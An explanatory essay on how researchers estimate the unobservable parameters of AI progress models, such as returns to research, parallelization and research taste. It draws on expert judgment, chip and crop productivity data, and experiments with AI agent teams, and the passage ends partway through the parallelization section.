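# Estimating the unobservable parameters of AI progress models from expert judgment and analogue fields

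## The parameters these models need and why nobody can observe them

Models of AI progress are simulations that forecast how fast artificial intelligence will improve, particularly once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. A modeller writes a few equations that link researchers, computing power and the quality of AI software, chooses the numbers in them, called parameters, and runs the model forward in time. Most modellers use ranges instead of single numbers and run the equations many times with different draws from each range, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. Outsiders can estimate some parameters fairly well, such as the recent growth in computing power. No record exists for others, such as how research would go with a vast automated workforce or how much better one researcher's judgment is than another's. Modellers estimate these from the history of other research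 fields, AI's own past, company data, trials of AI tools and the answers of experts.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023), the oldest of the main models, is an economic growth model of how long the world would take to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes its core as three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, coded the model and put it online with *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI's own model, *GATE* (2025), places AI research inside a model of the whole economy, where AI raises output and part of the output pays for more AI. The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, started from the time human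 researchers alone would need to get between capability milestones, and shortened it to allow for AI's help. In December 2025 the same group published a successor, the *AI Futures Model*, a single simulation that runs from today's coding assistants to superintelligence.

Two simpler models make it easier to see how these models work. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, simulates only the period after full automation. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8.

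### The feedback loop

Researchers think of ways to improve AI software and run experiments on computer chips to find out which ones work. The ideas that work raise software efficiency (S), which is how much AI capability a given amount of computing power yields, relative to a base year. Most of these models use effective compute as their index of AI capability, calculated as S multiplied by the computing power used for training. More capable AI can take over more of the research tasks, which adds to the supply of research labour and so raises S further.

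AI Futures Project divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until an "Automated Coder" can replace a project's entire coding staff. Experiments become quicker to implement, but someone still has to decide which ones to run. The second stage automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends when an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. In the third stage, humans no longer contribute to the research, and the open question is whether each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last.

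### The idea production function

Growth economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into technical progress, and most of these models contain some version of it. For software efficiency it reads:

dS/dt = θ · S^(1−β) · R^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which S rises. R is research effort, which in the simplest version is the number of researchers, human or artificial.

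The parallelization exponent λ determines how much effective research effort increases as researchers are added. At λ = 1, effective effort grows in proportion to the number of researchers, while at λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers do only twice the effective work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why some loss is likely. A firm that doubles all its inputs can always double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one idea, since the second copy is mostly worthless.

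The difficulty exponent β sets how fast further improvements get harder as S rises. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of S = θ · R^λ / S^β

With a fixed staff and β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in S halves the growth rate. The easy discoveries have gone.

The remaining parameter, θ, is only a scale constant. GATE's equation for hardware research has the same form, with φ in place of β, and Epoch AI introduced the matching constant only so that the model reproduces current growth. Anyone who knows today's growth rate can solve for θ, but that rate is disputed. METR put the growth of S at fivefold a year in January 2026, while Forethought assumed a doubling every three months, which is sixteenfold a year.

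As long as the researchers are human, steady progress requires growing research effort. For S to grow at a steady rate g, R^λ must rise as fast as S^β, so research effort must grow at g · β/λ. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r. When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of research effort, which lets people estimate it from historical data. If effort has to double every time S doubles, r is 1.

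### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose now that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, so labour grows in proportion to S. Put R = S into the growth equation, with the constant of proportionality absorbed into θ:

growth rate of S = θ · S^λ / S^β = θ · S^(λ−β)

If r = λ/β is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as S rises. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as S rises. If r equals 1, S grows exponentially at the constant rate θ.

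How far r is above or below 1 matters too. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, r is 1.25, each doubling of S takes about 93% as long as the one before, and the growth rate doubles after ten doublings. If β is 0.6 instead, r is 0.83, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the growth rate halves after ten doublings. A difference of 0.2 in β, which no one would notice in a few years of ordinary progress, therefore determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. Forethought gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, so the threshold of 1 is well within the range.

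If the equation held without limit, S would reach infinity in finite time for any r above 1. Starting from S = 1, it would do so at time 1/(θ(λ−β)). Real software must have some limit, so Forethought adds a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting level and lets r decline to zero as S approaches it.

The step "labour grows in proportion to S" should be questioned more than it usually is. It assumes that the efficiency of running AI systems rises at the same rate as the efficiency of training them, as METR explicitly acknowledges. It also ignores the possibility that better software makes each AI researcher smarter, as well as reducing the compute needed to run it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two effects with two parameters. The first is the percentage by which a 1% rise in technology increases AI research input per unit of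 compute. The second is the percentage by which the same rise shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The simple derivation sets the first parameter to exactly 1 and assumes that the human-only share is already zero.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a more general condition, that acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities exceeds 1. (An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another.) The first is the return to research, which reduces to λ/β for the equation above. The other two are the response of research effort to AI capability and the response of capability to software efficiency. The simple derivation assumes that the product of these last two is 1. The paper treats the response of research effort to capability as unknown, so it works out what range of values would cross the threshold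 instead of picking one.

### Adding experiment compute

So far R has meant labour alone. Research also consumes experiment compute, the computing power that goes into running research experiments as opposed to final training runs or customers' use, and more researchers on the same chips have fewer chips each. Modellers combine the two inputs with a constant-elasticity function. It takes a weighted average of labour and compute, after raising each to a power ρ, and then undoes the power:

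X = [a · C^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here X is the amount of experimentation done, C is experiment compute, L is labour and a is the weight on compute. The exponent ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, which can also be expressed as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At ρ = 0 the function is Cobb-Douglas, C^a · L^(1−a), in which more labour always helps but with diminishing returns.

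If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, X cannot rise above a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) times C, however much labour is added. With equal weights and both inputs starting at 1, the ceiling is about 88 times the starting level for ρ = −0.155, but only 1.4 times for ρ = −2. There is no ceiling if ρ is zero or above.

Forethought uses the Cobb-Douglas form. If labour enters with exponent α and compute is fixed, the condition for acceleration becomes λα/β > 1, which is harder to meet than λ/β > 1. With a negative ρ, the condition gets even harder to meet as labour grows, because extra labour adds less and less, and any acceleration then has to come from something other than headcount.

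In the AI Futures Model, research effort is experimentation X multiplied by research taste. If the chips are fixed, extra coding labour no longer helps, and AI's taste improves as S^m, then the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β), so growth accelerates only if m is above β. This condition has the same form as the earlier one, with improving taste in place of a growing workforce.

### What each parameter means

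The table gives an example value for each main parameter. The values for λ, ρ and taste come from the AI Futures Model of December 2025. An analogue field, such as semiconductors, has measured research inputs and outputs, and modellers borrow its parameter values for AI.

| Parameter | Meaning | Example value | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| β, difficulty exponent | How fast further improvements get harder as S rises | 0.3 to 1 (METR's range) | AI's own history; analogue fields |
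| λ, parallelization exponent | How much of an increase in researchers survives as useful effort | About 0.5, for coding labour only | Studies of team size and research output; judgment |
| ρ, substitution | How well labour can replace experiment compute | About −0.155 (σ about 0.87) | Researchers' estimates of life with more or less compute; company spending |
| Research taste | Skill at choosing experiments and learning from them | Top researchers about 3.7 times the median | Surveys of researchers; since 2026, benchmarks |
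| Uplift | How many times faster work goes with AI than without it | 2 for coding labour (Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI Futures Project, August 2026) | Trials; staff surveys |

The exponent on labour means different things in these models. The λ of the AI Futures Model is not strictly the λ of the idea production function, because the model applies the exponent of 0.5 to coding labour alone, before combining that labour with experiment compute in the constant-elasticity function. The resulting research effort then enters the growth equation with no further exponent. Forethought's λ covers labour and compute together. METR uses a single exponent for labour that already includes labour's share relative to compute, and its stated ranges imply a value between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. Copying 0.5 from one model into another, or dividing it by METR's β to get r, would therefore mix quantities with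 different meanings.

Uplift can be misread in a similar way, because it may refer to a single task, to a researcher's labour or to overall research progress. The last two differ in METR's model. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks in negligible time, the labour goes 1/(1−f) times as fast, so automating half the tasks gives a labour uplift of 2. But labour is only one input to research. With METR's highest labour exponent, 0.35, doubling labour speeds up research progress by a factor of only 2^0.35, or about 1.27.

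### Why nobody can observe them

The modellers acknowledge that little of their parameter estimation rests on measurement. When AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model, it wrote that only some of the values have a basis in data and "the rest are intuitive guesses". METR describes its own model's values as "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and from asking around. Forethought warns that guesswork and subjective judgment significantly influence its results. Epoch AI tells users of GATE that the model's outputs are conditional forecasts, not the institute's own predictions, and that its quantitative results are much less reliable than the qualitative patterns.

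These parameters cannot be observed partly because the models describe conditions that have not occurred. No company has run its research with AI alone, so nobody has seen what a thousandfold increase in research labour does on fixed hardware. Testing the models against the past is of little use. METR considers a backtest of its model probably infeasible, because the model is mainly about automation, which was minimal before 2025.

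Data from ordinary conditions are of limited help, as the constant-elasticity function shows. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour raises experimentation by a factor of 1.41 if ρ = 0 and 1.40 if ρ = −0.155, a difference no realistic study could detect. If labour rises a hundredfold, the factors are 10 and 6.7, and if it rises a millionfold, they are 1,000 and 43. The two curves are practically identical over the range that has been observed and separate only in the range the forecast depends on. METR replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period it cares about, so the choice of ρ hardly affects its dates. That is a fair defence of a model that stops at 99% automation, but not of one that continues to superintelligence.

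Some of the missing evidence exists inside companies. To estimate ρ or λ properly, a researcher would want to know the compute and hours of work that went into each experiment at a leading AI developer, and what the experiment gained. Developers keep most of this private. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a first empirical estimate of the substitution between compute and labour at frontier developers, and proposed randomized trials to estimate it more reliably. It left for future work both the parallelization penalty and the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

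Forecasters have to rely on whatever evidence they can get. AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo reached his uplift figure of 2 by weighing a METR trial that found 1.04 to 1.2, a survey of Anthropic's staff with a geometric mean of 4, and a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. These estimates differ by a factor of almost four, even though they describe something that is happening now and that people could in principle measure. In December 2025 he also mentioned that private information, which readers cannot check, had pushed him towards shorter timelines.

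Research taste also has no agreed measure, so access to company records would not be enough to estimate it. The AI Futures Model defines taste by the value a researcher gets per selected experiment, but value has no natural unit, and several groups have built tests that measure different things. *TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, as a proxy for its influence on its field. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals. Estimated agreement between the researchers was 53% at first, barely better than chance. It reached 68% after they had discussed their disagreements in pairs and the authors had kept only the judgments made with strong confidence. If experts agree this weakly about which proposal is better, a single number for how much better the top researcher chooses is poorly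 supported.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, compared AI models' rankings of experiments with the experiments' outcomes. Six models proposed and ranked 415 small experiments, a separate program attempted all of them, and AI auditors judged the results. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than picking the experiment the model had written down first.

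*TasteVal* (2026) comes closest to what the forecasting models need. It fixes the research problem, separates the design of experiments from the coding, and expresses the result as a multiplier on compute. The baseline comes from 24 human experts who worked under the same budgets as the AI models, and the best AI model outperformed it at 40 GPU-hours. However, the eight tasks are small and easy to verify, and the benchmark leaves out the choice of problem, which is a large part of what people mean by taste.

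Anthropic's Opus 5 was near chance at predicting the researchers' preferences in the test by Baig and colleagues. In the same month, however, AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from another evaluator, P-Zero Research, that put Opus 5 level with human experts on verifiable tasks. Both findings could be right, since judging a proposal on paper and steering a series of quick experiments are different skills. AI progress models use a single taste parameter for both.

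In response to the P-Zero evaluation, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI Futures Model, raised his multiplier for top researchers over the median from 3.7 to 4. He also somewhat raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves with effective compute. Kokotajlo did not change his estimates. His multiplier was already 4, and his estimate of AI's improvement was already higher than Lifland's.

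## Research productivity in semiconductors and other fields

A modeller with no direct evidence on r can turn to fields where researchers have measured both research effort and its results. The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), which found that research effort has risen steeply in a wide range of industries while progress per researcher has fallen. A 2017 working paper of the same title gives estimates of β for individual fields.

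### How the economists measured it

The method rests on a piece of accounting:

growth rate of output = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers once produced 2% growth a year and it now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. Many growth models assume that research productivity stays constant, which implies that a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever. Bloom and colleagues tested that assumption.

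Ideas have no natural unit, so the economists define one idea as a proportional improvement. Under this definition, a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. The economists admit that the definition is convenient, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

To measure research input, they mostly divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is the number of researchers the money could have hired. Dividing by wages instead of consumer prices matters because wages rise as the economy becomes more productive, so the same team costs more every decade. Without this correction, the team's research productivity would seem to fall even if its results stayed the same. The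 method also gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided that they earn less. They convert equipment spending the same way, so a machine bought for ten times the annual wage counts as ten effective researchers for that year.

In the main calculations, the economists set λ to 1, which assumes no loss from duplicated work. They argue that a lower value would change the size of the decline but not its direction.

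### Chips, crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. This is 35% growth a year with continuous compounding. To measure the research effort behind this growth, Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Effective research grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at roughly the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

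American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Between 1969 and 2009, effective research on better seeds grew 23-fold for corn and sixfold for wheat. Research productivity across the four crops fell by about 6% a year if only seed research is counted, and by about 4% a year if research on crop protection is included.

In medicine, drug companies' effective research rose ninefold from 1970 while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend, and research productivity fell 3.5% a year. For diseases, the economists compared years of life saved with the number of publications and, separately, with the number of published clinical trials. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one in 2006. Productivity in cancer research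 had risen from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell.

They also studied companies listed on the American stock market, because the case studies might not be typical. Among 469 firms they could follow over three decades, research productivity measured by sales growth fell 11.1% a year. The sample includes only decades in which a firm grew, but the decline persists when the economists relax that rule. For the American economy as a whole, effective research has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) grew by about 1.5% a year over the period and has slowed somewhat.

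### From growth rates to r

The growth equation for AI software fits any of these fields if S stands for whatever the field improves, such as transistors per chip. When growth is steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as S^β, which gives a shortcut to r from the growth rates of research effort (g_R) and output (g_S):

λ · g_R = β · g_S, and r = λ/β = g_S / g_R

For chips, r is 35/6.8, or about 5.1, and for the whole economy it is 1.5/4.3, or about 0.35. Both figures come from the same economists using the same method, but they differ by a factor of nearly 15 and fall on opposite sides of the threshold at 1.

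The working paper reports β instead of r. It calculates β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth rate of output. With λ set to 1, r is 1/β. Unlike the shortcut, this method also works when growth is slowing, so the working paper's β of 3.4 for the whole economy implies an r of 0.29 instead of the shortcut's 0.35.

The values in the table depend heavily on the choice of field. The values for the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity and for agriculture as a whole come from the *Online Appendix* to the study (2019), which uses a slightly faster-growing wage series.

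| Field and measure of output | β (with λ = 1) | r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, transistors per chip | 0.2 | about 5 |
| Semiconductor industry, total factor productivity | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Listed firms, market value | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed firms, employment | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| US agriculture, total factor productivity | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| US economy, total factor productivity | 3.4 | 0.3 |
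| Corn yields, all research on yields | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 7.2 | 0.14 |

The value of r differs by a factor of more than 35 between corn and chips. Forethought's range for AI software, 0.4 to 3.6, is narrower than the range across these fields. For listed firms, r can fall on either side of the threshold depending on whether the estimate uses sales or market value.

Chips have the lowest β even though their research productivity has fallen faster than the whole economy's, because the chip industry's research effort and output both rose so quickly. After transistor counts double, the industry needs only about 15% more researchers to maintain the same growth rate (2^0.2 is 1.15), while the whole economy needs more than ten times as many after total factor productivity doubles (2^3.4 is 10.6). Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips is so strong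 that firms keep adding researchers despite the falling return on each one.

### Why steady growth gives only the ratio

The shortcut gives only the ratio λ/β. Doubling both λ and β changes neither the ratio nor the fit to any period of steady growth. For chips, λ = 1 with β = 0.19 fits the record exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.10, or λ = 0.2 with β = 0.04. The β of 0.2 in the table therefore depends on the assumption that λ is 1. A modeller who combines that β with a λ of 0.5 from another source would get an r of 2.5, half of what the chip data imply.

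These pairs of values lead to very different forecasts once research effort stops growing steadily. If the effective research workforce suddenly became ten times larger, the growth rate would at first be ten times higher with λ = 1, about three times higher with λ = 0.5, and only 1.6 times higher with λ = 0.2. Now suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so that the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). In the simple model, r determines whether growth accelerates, and it does for every pair because r is always 5.1. How fast it accelerates depends heavily on λ as well. The growth rate doubles after 1.2 doublings of S if λ is 1, but only after about six if λ is 0.2.

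Economists can separate the two exponents only when the pace of research effort changes. After a sudden rise in effort, the initial jump in the growth rate reflects λ, and the slower decline that follows as easier discoveries run out reflects β. The chip industry has expanded steadily for decades, so it is very poorly suited to this method. Estimates of λ have to come from other evidence, such as the output of research teams of different sizes.

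### Disputes over outputs and inputs

One objection is that ideas only look harder to find because the economists expect each researcher to deliver a constant percentage improvement. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, asks "why should that be the benchmark?" If each researcher adds a constant amount to a growing total, the percentage improvement falls even though no researcher is producing less. This seems right as a point about the word "harder", and the economists partly concede it in their remark about a better title. The objection matters little for models of AI progress, because the threshold at r = 1 marks whether successive doublings take more or less time, and a doubling is a percentage improvement.

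For medicine, the economists measure progress in absolute terms instead of percentages. They count years of life saved, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a constant number of years per decade, and for drugs they count approvals. They give no β for these cases because its value would depend on the units. Medical research therefore supports the general finding that research productivity is falling, but it provides no value of r to use in AI progress models.

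The choice of which R&D to count towards Moore's law makes a bigger difference, and Bloom and colleagues tried several options. The narrowest industry-wide count, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents in semiconductors, gives an eightfold rise in effort and an r of 7.3. A broad count gives a 26-fold rise and an r of 4.6. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold rise and an r of 2.6. The Intel figure is hard to take seriously as an estimate for the field, because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of semiconductor R&D in 1971 and most of the rise came from the company's own growth. Even with this count, r for chips is well above 1.

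Estimates for other fields are less robust. If research on crop protection is included, effective research on cotton rises only 1.7-fold, research productivity goes up, and β turns negative, at −0.9. Taken literally, this means that each improvement in cotton yields made the next one easier. More likely, yields and research budgets for a single crop are too noisy for a reliable estimate. Yields also depend on weather and pests, but these are unlikely to explain the slowdown in yield growth, since the OECD notes that broader measures of American farm technology show a slowdown too.

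Samples of firms are also biased, according to Scannell, who writes about drug research. Companies enter the datasets after a big success, and their results later drift back towards the industry average. A sample of such companies will show falling research productivity even if the industry's productivity is constant. This could exaggerate the decline measured among listed firms, though Scannell adds that many different measures of drug research also show a decline.

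Spillovers, meaning ideas that one field takes from another, could also distort the results. Bloom and colleagues reply that an advance in materials science that improves chips would raise the measured productivity of chip research. They argue that spillovers could therefore explain the fall in productivity only if they were larger at the start of the period than at the end, and they know of no evidence for this. Spillovers could still bias the estimate of r, however. If research outside the 41 companies produced part of the 35% growth, then 35/6.8 overstates the return to the companies' own effort, and the true value is lower than 5.

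### Newer work on patents and on researchers' ability

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and split the path from research to growth into two steps. In the first step, from research to ideas, they found no decline, since the average number of patents per unit of R&D has risen. In the second, from ideas to growth, firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in output per worker, and this link has been fairly steady. However, the growth that patenting does not account for has fallen. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), they also found little evidence of a decline common to all firms in high-quality patenting.

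One reply is that patents do not represent a fixed amount of progress. If the typical patent now covers a smaller improvement, patents per researcher can rise while the improvement per researcher falls. The study's second step is some evidence against this, because smaller improvements per patent would probably have weakened the link between patents and growth. But the disagreement is partly about how to define an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas by the growth they produce, so by their measure anything that slows growth at a given level of research effort reduces research productivity.

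An essay in the magazine *Asterisk* blames markets, where innovations face greater barriers to commercial use and innovative firms fail to gain market share. If this explanation is right, the table's values for the whole economy and for listed firms would be too low as measures of research itself, since the obstacle came after the research was done. The chip value would barely change, because the economists count transistors rather than sales. This would weaken the case for a low r more than the case for a high one.

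EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the patent findings to AI and asks whether a huge supply of artificial researchers would help the economy much if ideas were never the constraint. This question concerns AI's effect on national output. The findings have little bearing on how fast software efficiency grows, because an AI company that finds a more efficient training method can use it in its own next model without first winning customers.

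Other economists accept that research productivity has fallen but dispute the cause. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a substantial part of the fall comes from the growth of the research workforce. As a larger share of workers go into research, people with less talent for it join, and the average ability of researchers falls. Ekerdt and Wu estimate this effect by combining earnings data with a growth model in which workers choose whether to become researchers, and conclude that average ability has fallen substantially. They describe this part of the productivity decline as transitory, unlike the permanent decline that β is supposed to measure.

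Bloom and colleagues can answer that less able researchers earn less and so already count for less in their figures. This works only if pay follows research ability and if the wage they divide research spending by is for a group whose average ability stays constant. The second condition is doubtful, as they acknowledge, because many more people now go to college. When they correct for this by letting the wage grow one percentage point a year faster, their appendix reports that β for the whole economy falls to 2.5, and r rises to 0.4. For chips, r stays at 0.2. The correction matters, but it leaves the economy-wide r far below the threshold.

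Bhattacharya and Packalen (2020) argue for another cause in *Stagnation and Scientific Incentives*. They claim that judging scientists by their citations has changed what scientists choose to work on, and that this change caused scientific stagnation. If they are right, some of the measured decline comes from how academic careers work and would not carry over to a workforce of AI systems that are not rewarded for citations.

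### What must match before a value can transfer to AI

Values of r from different fields can be compared only if the units of output match, because r depends on them. Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit area, grew by 35% a year. The same progress could be measured by the number of transistors that fit along a line, which is the square root of the density and grew by 17.5% a year. The research effort is the same, so r drops from 5.1 to 2.6. In general, raising an index of output to the power k multiplies r by k. A threshold at r = 1 is therefore meaningful for AI only if output is measured so that doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run. Transistor density is a reasonable match, since twice as many transistors can do very roughly twice as much computing. Corn yield per acre has no such connection to the research workforce.

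A second difficulty with units is that the product itself may change. Clancy points out that an ear of corn is more or less the same thing as it was fifty years ago, while a phone is not. AI models are more like phones. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring software efficiency as the reduction in computing power needed to reach a fixed capability, but only for capabilities that older models already had.

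The chip analogy is weakest on equipment. Bloom and colleagues count all R&D spending, so their r describes the effect of increasing researchers and their machines together. In the scenario that matters for AI, only labour grows, so a modeller who assumes Cobb-Douglas has to multiply the chip value of r by labour's exponent α. With α = 0.5, r falls from 5.1 to about 2.6, and it drops below 1 if α is under 0.19. A negative ρ would lower r further.

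Dividing spending by wages also misses the enormous fall in the price of the computers that chip designers used over the period. A million dollars of computers counts as the same number of researchers whether the machines are slow or fast. Real research input therefore probably grew by more than 6.8% a year, which again means that r is below 5.

β may change as a field matures. In cancer research, productivity rose for about a decade before it started to fall, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. AI software is a young field, so a β averaged over decades of a mature field could be too low for the next few years and too high later, when software approaches whatever limit it has.

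On this criterion, chips have an advantage because their estimate rests on a much larger improvement. Transistor counts rose by a factor of about three million between 1971 and 2014, while crop yields only doubled and total factor productivity in the American economy rose less than fourfold over 85 years. A β estimated from a single doubling of corn yields is almost no evidence about the twentieth doubling. Forethought places the ceiling for AI software at least a millionfold above the starting level, and chips are the only field in the table with a record covering that much improvement.

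The research workforce would differ too, in ways that could make r higher or lower than the historical figures. Ekerdt and Wu describe average ability falling as more people are hired as researchers. Copies of an AI model are equally able, so adding copies would not have this effect, which would make r higher. The speed of automated research would make r lower. Bloom and colleagues note that duplicated work is likely to be worse if the number of researchers doubles within a year than if it doubles gradually, and automation could increase research labour far faster than it grew in any field in their data. Automated research would also benefit less from outside progress. The chip industry could draw on 43 years of progress in materials science and other fields, whereas an AI research effort that does decades of work in one year gets only one year of progress from everybody else.

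Nobody has measured most of these corrections, and even with the best-matched field I would not trust a borrowed r to better than a factor of several. Choosing chips because they also have to do with computers carries another risk. Of the 14 estimates of β in the working paper, 11 are above 1, which puts r below 1, and the chip estimate is the lowest except for a negative one for cotton. Eight of the 14 are for crops, so this is hardly a fair sample of research fields, but a modeller who picks chips is still picking an extreme case and needs a reason. Rapid progress in AI software is not enough of a reason, because it can come from a high r or from a rapid rise in research effort. Telling the two apart requires knowing how fast AI's research inputs have grown.

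## What happens when more researchers are added

We can estimate only the ratio λ/β from the steady record of a field such as chips, so evidence on the parallelization exponent λ itself has to come from comparing research groups of different sizes.

The value matters little for small increases and enormously for large ones.

| λ | Effort from 2 times as many researchers | From 100 times as many | From a million times as many |
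|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 4 times | 63 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 32 times | about 32,000 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

The forum post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* tested how much the exponent λ affects the dates in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation by five years with the model's best-guess settings and by two years with its aggressive ones. These delays are modest, given that the change nearly removes the benefit of extra researchers. But λ should matter more after full automation, when the research workforce can grow fastest.

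### Why twice the researchers make less than twice the progress

Researchers duplicate each other's work, even in small groups that keep good records. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four AI agents rewrote a software library in assembly code while sharing their attempts and notes. Two of them independently chose the same next step, submitted it within about two minutes of each other, and received identical scores. One agent posted a note to claim a direction, but the two overlapped again because the claim only helped if the other agent reread the right note.

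Coordination also takes time. Eight people form 28 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and 32 people form 496. Fred Brooks argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarises his reasoning as saying that communication overhead grows with the square of the team's size.

Some steps must be done in sequence. If a tenth of a project cannot be split up, 100 researchers finish it about nine times faster than one, and no number of researchers can finish it more than ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law, from computing. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because improvements have to go through several rounds of design and testing.

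Finally, Ekerdt and Wu argue that a growing field hires weaker recruits. A study that measures research effort by the number of researchers will include this effect in its estimate of λ, even though it has nothing to do with working in parallel.

### Which losses apply to copies of an AI

Copies of one AI system are equally capable, so adding more doesn't bring in weaker researchers, and they should also be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge and context as the old ones, and can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects the switch from human to machine research to cause a large but limited one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once.

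Adding copies of an AI researcher doesn't remove the sequential steps, and it could make duplication worse because the copies think alike. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have, since the copies would share the same biases. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared the written reasoning of AI agents and found that it overlapped more as the number of agents grew, and less in more varied groups. Similar wording is a crude measure of similar ideas, but this is the pattern one would expect if extra copies mostly repeat the earlier ones. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to modify than brains.

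### Estimates from human research

Charles Jones added the exponent λ to growth theory in 1995 to account for duplicated research, and economists call the resulting loss the "stepping on toes" effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 for the whole economy. It starts with a β estimate of 3.1, which assumes λ = 1, and lowers it to 2.4 to match the new λ. This barely changes the ratio λ/β, which goes from 0.32 to 0.31, so both pairs of values fit the historical data about equally well, and the data cannot show that 0.75 is right.

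Economists might be able to separate λ from β by comparing firms' patents with their research spending. But this comparison misses duplication when two firms patent similar work, and research spending covers equipment as well as people. Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of R&D rose, which would put the exponent above 1 if taken at face value, but research tools also improved over the same period.

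Studies of team size mostly measure what kind of work teams do. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human groups which found that large teams develop existing ideas while small teams find new ones, and that dense communication spreads good solutions quickly but ends exploration early. Neither these findings nor Brooks's argument gives a value for λ. Brooks's argument concerns projects that are already late, where newcomers need training before they can help, and copies of an AI would need far less training.

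### Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI agents make it possible to run the same project with one researcher or a hundred, which nobody could afford to do with people. Wang and colleagues ran up to 100 copies of a small model for 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up chip code and writing formal proofs. When the agents worked alone and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that 100 did.

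A simple statistical model explains why the gains run out. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent attempts is approximately

μ + σ · √(2 ln N)

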